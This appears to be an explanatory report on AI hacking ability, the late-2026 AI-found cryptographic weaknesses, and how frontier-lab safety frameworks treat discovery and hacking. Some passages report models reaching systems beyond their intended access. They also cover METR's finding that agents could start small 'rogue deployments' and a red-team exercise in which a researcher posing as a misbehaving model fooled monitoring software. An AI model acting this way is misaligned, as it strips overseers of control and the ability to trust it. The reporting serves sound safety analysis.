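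AISI describes this gap as preparation time for defenders, but they may have less time than the gap suggests. Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw no later than 135 days after reporting it. Suppose Anthropic reports a flaw on the day its model becomes available, and the patch comes out 135 days later. If an equally capable open model arrives after six to seven months, users have about seven to eleven weeks to install the patch. If it arrives after four months, attackers have the model about two weeks before the patch comes out. Defenders have even less time for flaws that experts haven't yet checked.

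*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for six releases of Firefox from security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. Each exploit cost about $1,000. Attackers who could do this could break in before even the most careful users could update.

Open models with this ability have not yet caused the disaster some people feared. In April, Anthropic warned that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. In the autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, and that little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview to everyone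 in April.

A wave of critical flaws then came to light in October, along with more reports of hacks, and some people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He points out that attackers still need more than an exploit. In the Firefox case, they would also have to get people to visit a malicious website. At the end of October, the worst disruption was still limited to companies that run large digital services, though emergency response teams were under strain. A few weeks is a short test, and anyone who had quietly broken into a power company would have good reason to wait before using that access.

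### Does skill at hacking predict other dangerous abilities?

Hacking is useful as a warning sign partly because researchers can measure it well. AISI uses 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from those a data analyst might manage to those that require ten years' experience. It also tests models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Researchers can count the steps each model completes and repeat the test on every new model. By contrast, the largest laboratory trial of AI help in biology took so long that developers released four new models before it ended.

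Zero-days also directly test whether a model can make discoveries. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about, so finding one must be a real discovery. Researchers in other sciences rarely have both thousands of unknown but findable facts to test a model on and a quick way to check each answer.

Hacking is also a useful warning sign because it depends on general abilities. Anthropic did not specifically train Mythos Preview to hack, and the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. A sudden jump in hacking is therefore evidence that those abilities have jumped too. Someone who treated Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a sign that AI would soon solve hard problems in other technical fields would have been right about mathematics within months. But AI was improving at mathematics at the same time,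 for many of the same reasons, so its progress there could equally have served as a warning about hacking.

The main reason to doubt that hacking ability predicts dangerous discoveries is that exploits are unusually easy to check. A model that suspects a memory flaw can run the program and see whether it crashes, and a standard tool detects memory errors almost perfectly. Thousands of bad guesses therefore do little harm, as long as a few are good. All 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 found and Anthropic reported to Firefox's makers were real.

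Suppose a model produces 1,000 ideas and only one is right. Testing them all with a perfect test that costs $20 per idea would find the right one for $20,000. If each test is instead a laboratory experiment that costs $1,000 and wrongly passes 5% of bad ideas, the first round costs $1 million and leaves about 50 wrong ideas along with the right one. Researchers then have to repeat the experiments or design better ones, and each round may take weeks. A model that looks brilliant in a field with cheap, reliable tests could therefore be of little practical use in a field that depends on experiments like these.

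METR found a similar pattern when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, says that when progress was easy to verify, AI agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as rebuilding existing programs, finding security flaws and making code run faster. The agents were significantly weaker when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of how an opponent might react. METR based this on six benchmarks, the companies' own accounts of how they use agents, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to imitate sunlight.

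AI acquired some hacking skills early, but not others. A flaw is easy to verify once found, but success at avoiding detection during a long attack is harder to verify, because the attacker may not learn of a mistake until somebody shuts off access. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they don't measure the ability to avoid detection. A high score on these tests is good evidence that a model can find and exploit flaws, but weaker evidence that it could carry out a major attack against a well-defended target.

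Like success in mathematics, hacking skill should therefore be a better guide to progress in AI research than in virology. Hacking tests could also miss a danger. The AI models that King and colleagues used to design bacteriophages in 2025 were trained on genomes and could not hack anything. A future model of the same kind might become dangerous while scoring zero on a hacking test. And if a developer trained a general-purpose model to be bad at hacking, its low score would no longer indicate how well it reasoned about other subjects.

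### The order in which developers declared thresholds

If hacking ability gave early warning of other dangers, AI models would generally cross developers' thresholds for hacking first, but they have not. OpenAI says its models were approaching its "High" threshold for biology in June 2025, but it was still preparing for "High" hacking ability late that year.

| Date | Field | What the developer declared |
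|---|---|---|
| During 2025 | Biology | Several developers could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices make weapons |
| June 2025 | Biology | OpenAI's models were approaching "High" |
| Late 2025 | Hacking | OpenAI was preparing for models that would reach "High" |
| By August 2026 | Hacking | OpenAI had rated several models "High", including GPT-5.6 Sol |
| August 2026 | Hacking | OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" for Astra |
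| September 2026 | Hacking | OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached "Critical" |
| September 2026 | Biology and chemistry | Anthropic placed Fable 5.1 in the category for models that could help someone with basic training make weapons |
| November 2026 | AI research | Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress |

At the level of help with known weapons, AI reached the threshold in biology before hacking, so hacking was not a warning sign. At the most severe level OpenAI defines, hacking came first, and it could still prove to be a warning sign for biology if a similar danger arrives there later. If hacking was a warning sign for automated research, it came about three months ahead, which is the gap between OpenAI's declaration about Astra and Anthropic's declaration about AI research. The two companies use different definitions.

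The dates also depend on where each developer set its thresholds and how well it can test for each danger. Helping a novice follow a known method in biology may be easier than breaking into many well-defended systems without human help, in which case AI would reach the biology threshold first even if it were improving equally fast in both fields. A developer with no good way to measure a danger may also have to declare early that it cannot rule that danger out, while one that can test hacking properly may wait until a model succeeds.

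Three fields can come in six orders, so a random guess had a one in six chance of matching this one. The declarations also aren't independent, because developers train their models in similar ways and watch what their competitors announce. This single sequence disproves the claim that hacking always comes first, but it is far too short to show what usually comes next or how long people would have to prepare.

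### Hacking as a route to catastrophe

AI hacking could cause a catastrophe directly, whether or not it warns of other dangers. For example, an attack could hit many essential services at once. Unrelated organisations often run the same software, so a single flaw can expose all of them. If ten power companies each had a 10% chance of being offline on a given day, and these chances were independent, all ten would be offline together on one day in 10 billion. If the only cause of failure were a flaw in a program that all ten used, they could all be offline together on one day in ten. A widespread attack would also prevent power companies from getting spare electricity and repair crews from their neighbours, and hospitals from sending patients elsewhere when their computers fail, as they normally do.

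Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that this danger is close enough for governments to set binding deadlines for protecting critical infrastructure. In its tests, a leading model carried out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself. The paper also mentions reports that suspected Chinese state hackers used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country in August. The consultancy sells cybersecurity services, so it benefits if governments accept this argument. Causing lasting physical damage also takes more than breaking into a network. To keep the power off for months, an attacker has to understand the equipment at each site and stop operators from switching to manual control. In METR's assessment, AI agents were weakest at this sort of work, because it depends on strategy and on predicting what other people will do.

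The other possibility is that AI systems escape human control. To spread, a model would have to copy its weights to outside computers, keep running there unnoticed and survive attempts to shut it down. Hacking helps most with getting into those computers. In 2026, several models broke into systems their developers had not meant them to reach. One was a Meta model that, according to Meta, a testing company had accidentally left with internet access (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

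METR concluded in the spring that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more durable rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Astra appeared after that assessment.

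A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private, whereas the most advanced models still had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. METR judged that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read similar notes of the researcher's planning. This protection would disappear if future models could plan like this without writing it down.

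Hacking could also spread dangerous abilities from other fields. If a developer built a model that could design new pathogens and kept it private, a thief who copied the weights would have the same model without training it. AISI notes that people can often remove a model's safeguards easily once they have its weights. In August, OpenAI introduced stricter controls for Astra, including stronger protection and encryption of model weights.

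## What did the cryptographic discoveries of late 2026 show?

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. Unlike the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a discovery like this might let someone do something new, such as read other people's messages or forge their signatures.

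### How public-key cryptography works

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact exchange secrets over a network where anyone can listen. Each side has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a private key, which is the only key that can unlock it. Each side can also sign a file with its private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A phone uses these signatures to check whether an update came from its manufacturer.

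RSA, one of the most widely used methods, builds the keys from two secret prime numbers. Suppose the primes are 3 and 11. The owner publishes their product, 33, and an exponent, which in this example is also 3. To send the owner the number 4, you raise it to the power 3, which gives 64, divide by 33 and send the remainder, 31. The owner's private number is 7. Raising 31 to the power 7 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. The private number is 7 because 3 × 7 is one more than a multiple of 20, which is (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). To find the private number, an eavesdropper has to split 33 into 3 and 11.

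33 is easy to factor, but RSA-2048 uses 617-digit numbers, and nobody has published a practical way to factor those on an ordinary computer or proved that none exists. People trust RSA because mathematicians have tried for decades to find one and failed. The other main family of methods, based on elliptic curves, depends on a different problem that is also believed, but not proved, to be hard.

A large quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) notes that the algorithm for splitting numbers this way already exists, but the machine needed to run it does not. NIST, the US standards agency, has therefore approved "post-quantum" methods that depend on other mathematical problems.

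### Why a broken method is harder to fix than a bug

A weakness in a cryptographic method affects every product that uses it, however carefully written, whereas a software bug affects one program and its maintainers can fix it on their own. Replacing a cryptographic method is harder because both ends of a connection have to support the new one, and some older devices have the old one built into their chips. US government standards stopped allowing 1024-bit RSA keys for new signatures after 2013, but researchers were still studying how to attack them in late 2026 because some older systems still used them.

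Even a perfect replacement can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Suppose each of a sender's messages has to stay secret for 15 years. If the sender switches methods at the end of 2030, the last message sent the old way has to withstand attack until the end of 2045. Switching in mid-2027 would bring that date forward to mid-2042, but it wouldn't protect a message recorded in 2025.

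Signatures pose a different problem, which the NSA calls "trust now, exploit later". A forger needs a working attack while people still accept the old signatures, so switching to new ones before then removes the danger. If the attack comes first, the forger could make a malicious update look genuine, and people would have reason to distrust the system that normally delivers repairs.

Cryptographers can reasonably call a discovery a weakness even if it doesn't make an attack practical. Suppose the best attack on a method takes 2¹²⁸ steps. A supercomputer that performs a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years to finish it. A discovery that cut the number of steps by a factor of a million would reduce the time to about 11 million years, while one that cut it by a factor of 10 billion billion would reduce the time to 34 seconds.

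Small weaknesses still matter because later researchers can build on them. In 2005, Chinese researchers showed that SHA-1, a method for producing short fingerprints of files, was weaker than its designers had intended. It took until 2017 for a team from Google and a Dutch research institute to produce two different files with the same fingerprint. AI might make that kind of progress much faster.

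### What AI had found by November

Before December, the companies published their cryptographic results. In July, Anthropic announced that its researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers, and to find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher that encrypts and decrypts data with the same key. Neither result affected any system in use.

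The two results differ in how easily outsiders can check them. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that one attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. A result that only makes an impractical attack somewhat more efficient, like the one on AES, is harder to check, even with a Lean proof.

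In September, an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help split a 270-digit number into its prime factors. Claude sped up the work by helping to coordinate the computers, but it didn't discover a new algorithm.

Google DeepMind's work in November was closer to discovery. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents working with cryptographers found cheaper ways to forge signatures made with 1024-bit RSA keys and to factor the numbers behind those keys. Keys of 2048 bits and longer remain secure, so anyone still using 1024-bit keys could switch to longer ones without giving up RSA. But the work gave owners of old equipment another reason to replace it, and it showed that AI could help improve attacks on a method that experts had studied for almost half a century.

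On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers about the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. One describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack them, while the other three support their security. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the new attack would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The papers are unrelated to the weaknesses the companies withheld, though the two announcements came within a week of each other and many people confused them.

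### The weaknesses the companies withheld

On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies judged that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. It warned that the discoveries and quantum computing together present a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

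Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two messages, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be true. If only a well-funded intelligence agency could exploit a weakness, and only after years of further work, it would seriously endanger state secrets but not someone paying a bill online.

Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms in current use. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and said the public should not worry about their bank accounts. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels.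 The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048 (as relayed by bloomingbit in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, 2026).

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI then published a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months and promptly told the US government. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They have not disclosed which algorithms are affected, their methods, or the exact dates of discovery. They have also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun strengthening safeguards against the use of their models to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

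People outside the companies and governments can't tell how much of the work the models did, or what the findings would let an attacker do. If either company had a complete and affordable attack, it could prove this without revealing its method, for instance by factoring a large number chosen by someone else. A partial weakness is harder to prove without revealing it. For now, the public has to trust two companies that compete to show how capable their models are, and governments that can't disclose everything they have seen.

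The companies stress that the weaknesses "have always existed", so AI did not create them, and somebody else may have found them earlier and kept quiet. Cryptographic discoveries have been kept secret before. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's codebreaking agency, invented a method equivalent to RSA in 1973, four years before the public version, and the government kept it secret until 1997. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, which also suggests that others could soon do the same, but it is unclear whether the two companies found the same ones.

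### How quickly people can switch

Governments had set timetables for the move to post-quantum methods before anyone announced these discoveries. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order with deadlines for federal systems. *Quantum Threat to Encryption is Now a Federal Procurement Issue*, by the security vendor Qtonic Quantum, gives the deadlines for the most important systems as 2030 and 2031. In October, NIST published a roadmap to help organisations plan the change (Dille, 2026, *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards*).

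| Systems | Timetable before December | Response in December |
|---|---|---|
| New US national security systems | Must support post-quantum methods from 2027 | NSA urged operators to "immediately accelerate" |
| Older US national security systems that can't support them | Phase out by 2030 | NSA urged operators to "immediately accelerate" |
| Most important US federal systems | 2030 and 2031 | Administration said it had sped up the transition |
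| Highest-priority British systems | End of 2030 | No change, but the NCSC stressed that the deadline is not optional |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | Several years away | First half of 2027, with critical systems sooner |

The companies' new date is about three and a half years earlier than the British deadline, partly because a technology company controls most of its own software, while a government depends on thousands of suppliers and old machines. But Anthropic and OpenAI also know exactly what they found, and the fact that they are spending money to move this quickly is better evidence of concern than what they say. That evidence isn't conclusive, because both companies are obvious targets for spies and would look careless if they delayed.

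An attacker's timetable is harder to estimate. If open-weight models trailed the companies' models in cryptography by the six to seven months that Barry estimated for hacking, one with the same ability could appear by about mid-2027. The lag could be longer, because that estimate doesn't include unreleased models. Even with a model able to find a weakness, someone would still have to ask it the right question and pay for the computing.

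Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and people whose devices update automatically will get the protection without doing anything. The remaining systems are probably harder to change. Bitcoin, for example, uses elliptic curves to prove who owns each coin, and the companies have not said whether their findings affect elliptic curves. If Bitcoin needed a new signature method, owners would have to move their coins to addresses that used it, because no company could do it for them. Owners who had lost their keys could not move their coins.

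People had a replacement ready because they had spent years preparing for quantum computers. Green, quoted by Willison (2026), called this the best possible time for AI to become good at breaking codes, unless it undermines every hard problem that cryptographers rely on. The HAWK result shows that replacements can fail too, which is why the NCSC recommends "cryptographic agility", meaning that engineers should build systems that let them easily swap one method for another. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) likewise treats agility, rather than trust in any one algorithm, as the measure of readiness.

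### Does this belong under hacking or discovery?

The findings fit a hacking threshold because they would probably be used to attack computer systems. But most hacking tests measure whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a program, and a model could excel at the mathematics of cryptography and still fail to break into a company network. OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking covers attacks on many well-protected systems. A cryptographic weakness that takes years of further work to exploit may not count, even if it eventually exposes far more people.

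The findings also resemble a dangerous discovery. The companies' researchers can't unlearn them, and no patch can protect messages that have already been recorded. The findings could also give whoever holds them an advantage over everyone else. The NSA collects foreign intelligence, so it could exploit such a weakness as well as defend against it. It has reduced the value of any such advantage, at least for future messages, by urging a faster switch to the replacement. But the findings are much less dangerous than Bostrom's black ball because a good replacement exists, and they have not brought mass killing any closer. Whether they make a sudden shift of power much easier depends on details that only the companies and governments know.

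Neither kind of threshold fits well if it applies only before a model's release. Most safety tests use practice problems to measure a model's capability. But when a developer tests whether a model can find an unknown weakness in real cryptography, a successful test reveals one. The danger then exists before anyone decides whether to release the model, and deleting the model would not remove it, so the developer has to protect the result as well as the model's weights.

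The case is also ambiguous evidence about warning signs. OpenAI confirmed Astra's "Critical" hacking ability three months before the joint statement, but the companies withheld the discovery dates, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra reached that threshold before the weaknesses were found. The sequence is clearer for the July results, because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's hacking ability in April and the same model's cryptographic results in July. The model may have had both abilities from the start, and researchers may have taken longer to notice the second. In that case, hacking ability was a useful clue about where to look, but it gave no time to prepare before the cryptographic ability existed.

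### An emergency response without a written rule

The companies cited no threshold or written procedure when they explained their actions, but they took several of the steps a break-glass rule might require, including telling a government, restricting access and preparing defenders. On the night of 2 December, Anthropic and OpenAI joined Apple, Amazon, Google, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Oracle in urging organisations to adopt post-quantum methods as soon as possible. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had received a briefing and called the matter "a big deal".

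They could do this without revealing the weaknesses because the advice was the same whichever algorithm was affected. The secrecy still made it harder to set priorities, since a hospital that can replace only one system this year would want to know which of its methods is weakest. Specialists began publishing guesses about the affected algorithms within a day of the NSA's warning.

The rumours had started earlier. In late November, Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" the two companies had important results about breaking codes. False claims that AI had broken RSA then spread online. On 30 November, Germany's cybersecurity agency announced that its experts were investigating a claim about RSA-2048 (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). It is unclear whether anyone had briefed the agency. Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the official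 warnings, and the companies took three more days to explain that the findings were theirs.

A plan written in advance could have settled which allies to tell, who would answer rumours, how to describe a serious but not immediate danger, and when to tell the public more. Anthropic's 135-day limit for software flaws would be far too short here. It would run out on 19 April 2027 if counted from the joint statement, possibly before the company had finished moving its own systems.

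## How do laboratory safety frameworks treat discovery and hacking?

Anthropic and OpenAI cited no threshold when they withheld their cryptographic findings, but both have thresholds for some other kinds of discovery. Each has one for models that could help people invent biological or chemical weapons and another for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI also has two thresholds for hacking, while Anthropic has none, although its Mythos Preview did much to start the alarm about hacking.

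### Anthropic's threshold for new weapons

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily that sabotage by those systems could make a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers automated research.

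A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The team wants to design a new agent, test it, prepare it for use and spread it. Without the model, it would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The model crosses the threshold if it can take that specialist's place and the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, which has officially killed about seven million people. Anthropic compares this team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023, so its baseline is fixed, like OpenAI's.

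The definition describes a real obstacle. Anthropic is in effect asking whether a model could give the kind of help that the visiting designers gave the anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk.

The definition could still miss some dangerous inventions. A model that helped the team invent a terrible new toxin but not spread it would stay below the threshold, even though a more capable group might then steal the design. The definition also assumes that some human specialist could do the job. Anthropic would presumably count a weapon that no living specialist could have designed, but testers who compare a model with specialists may not think to look for one.

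In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. The threshold now concerns a well-funded team, which need not belong to a state. Anthropic (2026) explains only that it revised the threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern".

When a model crosses the threshold for new weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to a wider range of requests. These protections include filters that block dangerous questions and answers, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic also promises to identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them, but it does not promise to stop developing the model.

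Trusted users can get exemptions from the filters. This makes sense for vaccine researchers, but a qualified scientist who wants to make mirror bacteria for a harmless purpose might get an exemption too.

### The "key domains" clause

Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to covering scientific discovery in general. It applies to AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or quickly upset the global balance of power. Anthropic lists energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples of these "key domains". A model that could do the work of a national weapons laboratory would qualify, and one that could do decades of reactor research in a year might too.

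But Anthropic then writes that "for now" its evaluations will focus on AI research. It will treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its own research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has dramatically accelerated AI progress. Neither condition concerns energy, robotics or weapons, so an AI system could transform submarine detection without meeting either one.

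Anthropic chose the narrower focus because AI research probably suits the current strengths of AI systems, ability in it is easier to assess than ability in other fields, and faster AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly.

AI research is easier for Anthropic to assess because the company employs AI researchers and can compare a model with them every day, whereas it has no reactor programme or navy.

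AI research suits current AI systems, but so do some other fields. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's attack on the HAWK signature method in July, four months before it said it had met its threshold for automated research. A model can therefore make a research-level discovery in a field that matters for security well before its developer declares the AI research threshold met.

The argument from acceleration resembles Karnofsky's case for using AI research as a proxy. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that its new threshold for AI research might be an "early warning sign" for automated research in other fields. Like Karnofsky's proxy, the threshold gives no warning if AI automates research in another field first, or if the danger comes from a specialised model trained only on genomes.

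The response to this threshold is much broader than the test for it. Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious projects to defend its models against the world's best-resourced attackers, to log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for signs of trouble, and to check regularly how its models behave. It also recommends that any developer at this level make a strong argument that using or stealing its models will not make anyone, including a team backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. That would cover harm from hacking or from an invention nobody had foreseen. But a model that is dangerous only in virology or sonar would not trigger this response.

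Anthropic presents this argument as a recommendation for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following it alone. Until February 2026, it had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development.

Anthropic still makes two promises to delay. If it has a clear lead, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it loses the lead. If all its leading competitors can make that argument for their own models, it will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs. Both promises apply only to models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research, so the ability to invent new weapons or take down a country's power grid would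 not trigger either promise by itself.

### Why Anthropic has no threshold for hacking

Anthropic does not explain why it left hacking out, beyond saying that it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and that other documents deal with other concerns. Amodei's view that cyberattacks are much less likely than biological attacks to kill on a vast scale may be part of the reason, but that is a guess. The 2024 and 2025 versions of the policy mentioned cyber operations as something to keep investigating, but they also set no threshold.

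Hacking could still matter under the other thresholds, for example because a model that can break into computers has more ways to sabotage its developer's work. Anthropic must also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and it can choose to discuss hacking there.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, even though no written threshold required this. On 2 April 2026, five days before announcing the model, it had clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if its policy does not require it. But without a written threshold, outsiders had no standard for judging whether Anthropic should have acted earlier. They would also have had little to cite against the company if it had put the model on general sale.

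### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI rates models in three fields: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. In the first two, a "High" rating largely concerns known dangers and a "Critical" rating new ones.

In biology, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it can help a novice create a known threat. A model is "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a known or new threat from start to finish by itself when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI compares the new threat to the agents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) considers most dangerous. A new pathogen that killed 50,000 people could meet this description, but that is far less harm than Anthropic's threshold requires.

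OpenAI rates a model "High" in hacking if it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected systems, or devise and carry out new attack strategies from only a general goal. OpenAI considers new kinds of attack the most serious because they are unpredictable and scarce.

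A model reaches "High" in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research.

OpenAI requires the most safeguards for models rated "High" in hacking. It must protect such a model against theft and misuse, and must also guard against the model misbehaving before using it widely inside the company. "High" in biology requires only the protection against theft and misuse. "High" in self-improvement requires only the security controls against theft, although OpenAI says it should by then have made significant progress on the larger investments that "Critical" will need. The extra safeguards for hacking make sense because of the risk of escape, but the rules are lightest for self-improvement, the ability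 most likely to produce discoveries.

In practice, a strict rating for hacking can make up for this. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was rated "Critical" in hacking and "High" in the other two fields. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the model deserves "Critical" in biology, but he isn't confident. He writes that he would worry more if it were not already "Critical" in hacking. Precautions for one field can protect against danger in another if they apply to the whole model, as limits on its internet access do, but a filter that recognises requests for exploits won't stop someone from asking about biological viruses.

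*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review from April 2025, welcomes that the new version explains more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together. The reviewer was moderately worried about the thresholds, especially the one for hacking, and objected that OpenAI mostly does not say how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Two companies could therefore claim to meet the same standard after doing very different amounts of checking.

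### "Unknown unknowns"

In the first version of its framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI conceded that its list of risks was almost certainly incomplete and promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet thought to list. It attached no threshold or test to this promise. The second version, from April 2025, has no heading for unknown unknowns.

OpenAI has dropped its explicit admission that its list of risks was incomplete, along with the duty to search for new ones that followed from it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the change as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". A vague promise to look for anything is hard to keep and even harder to check. OpenAI is still looking for new risks, since it says it will review its list periodically, or when it learns something significant, and that it draws on outside researchers,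 industry bodies and the US government.

OpenAI now has a list of "Research Categories" instead, which are abilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet all five criteria for close tracking. The five categories cover a model's ability to act independently for long periods, deliberately do badly on tests, copy itself and resist shutdown, undermine safeguards, and help with nuclear or radiological weapons. Only the last is about a branch of science, and the rest describe how a model might behave.

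The same revision removed persuasion from the tracked risks, which led to a dispute similar to the one over unknown dangers. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with many kinds of persuasion, but points out that the old "Critical" level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. He doesn't think a society could cope with such a model even if it knew in advance. When he asked OpenAI's o3 model about the company's reasoning, it called it "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing". A chatbot's opinion is weak evidence, but the description fits fairly well, because OpenAI applied its criteria consistently and they excluded something that could have been very dangerous.

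### The rewrite announced in August

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its current framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, most of the framework dates from 2023, and models are now approaching or reaching levels that its writers could only imagine at the time. OpenAI gave no date for the new version.

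The new version does not appear to have come out. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still assesses models in the same three fields and still uses the ratings "High" and "Critical".

The changes OpenAI described in August mainly concern how it contains and watches its models. This could help with unforeseen discoveries, because the isolation holds whatever the model is working on. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, takes a similar approach, with different protections for research, internal use and public release. But containing a model doesn't stop the people who run it from reading a dangerous result.

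### Google DeepMind, Amazon and Meta

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a separate level for models that could help an expert develop new biological threats. The company dropped that separate level in February 2025. The September 2025 version had a single level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which would cover a new weapon if it led to enough extra harm. That version also had levels for hacking, harmful manipulation, and accelerating or automating AI research. It covered other research only where that research contributed to one of these dangers.

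Amazon's February 2025 framework had thresholds for the same kinds of weapons, hacking and automated AI research. Its weapons threshold concerned help for non-experts. Meta's framework from the same month covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Meta started from catastrophic outcomes and considered whether a model could uniquely enable them. OpenAI says Meta's work partly inspired its own five criteria.

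The table compares the thresholds most relevant to discovery and hacking. The entries for Google DeepMind and Amazon describe their 2025 versions.

| Developer | Field | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | New weapons | Replace a scarce specialist in making a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 | Protections for more kinds of request, and advice to policymakers |
| Anthropic | Automated research | Replace all its research staff, or dramatically accelerate AI progress | Stronger security, internal logs and outside review, with delay only in certain competitive situations |
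| Anthropic | Hacking | No threshold | No set response |
| OpenAI | New weapons | Critical: help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make one without human help | Halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards |
| OpenAI | Automated research | High: match a mid-career engineer's help for every researcher | Security controls |
| OpenAI | Automated research | Critical: fully automate AI research | Halt, as above |
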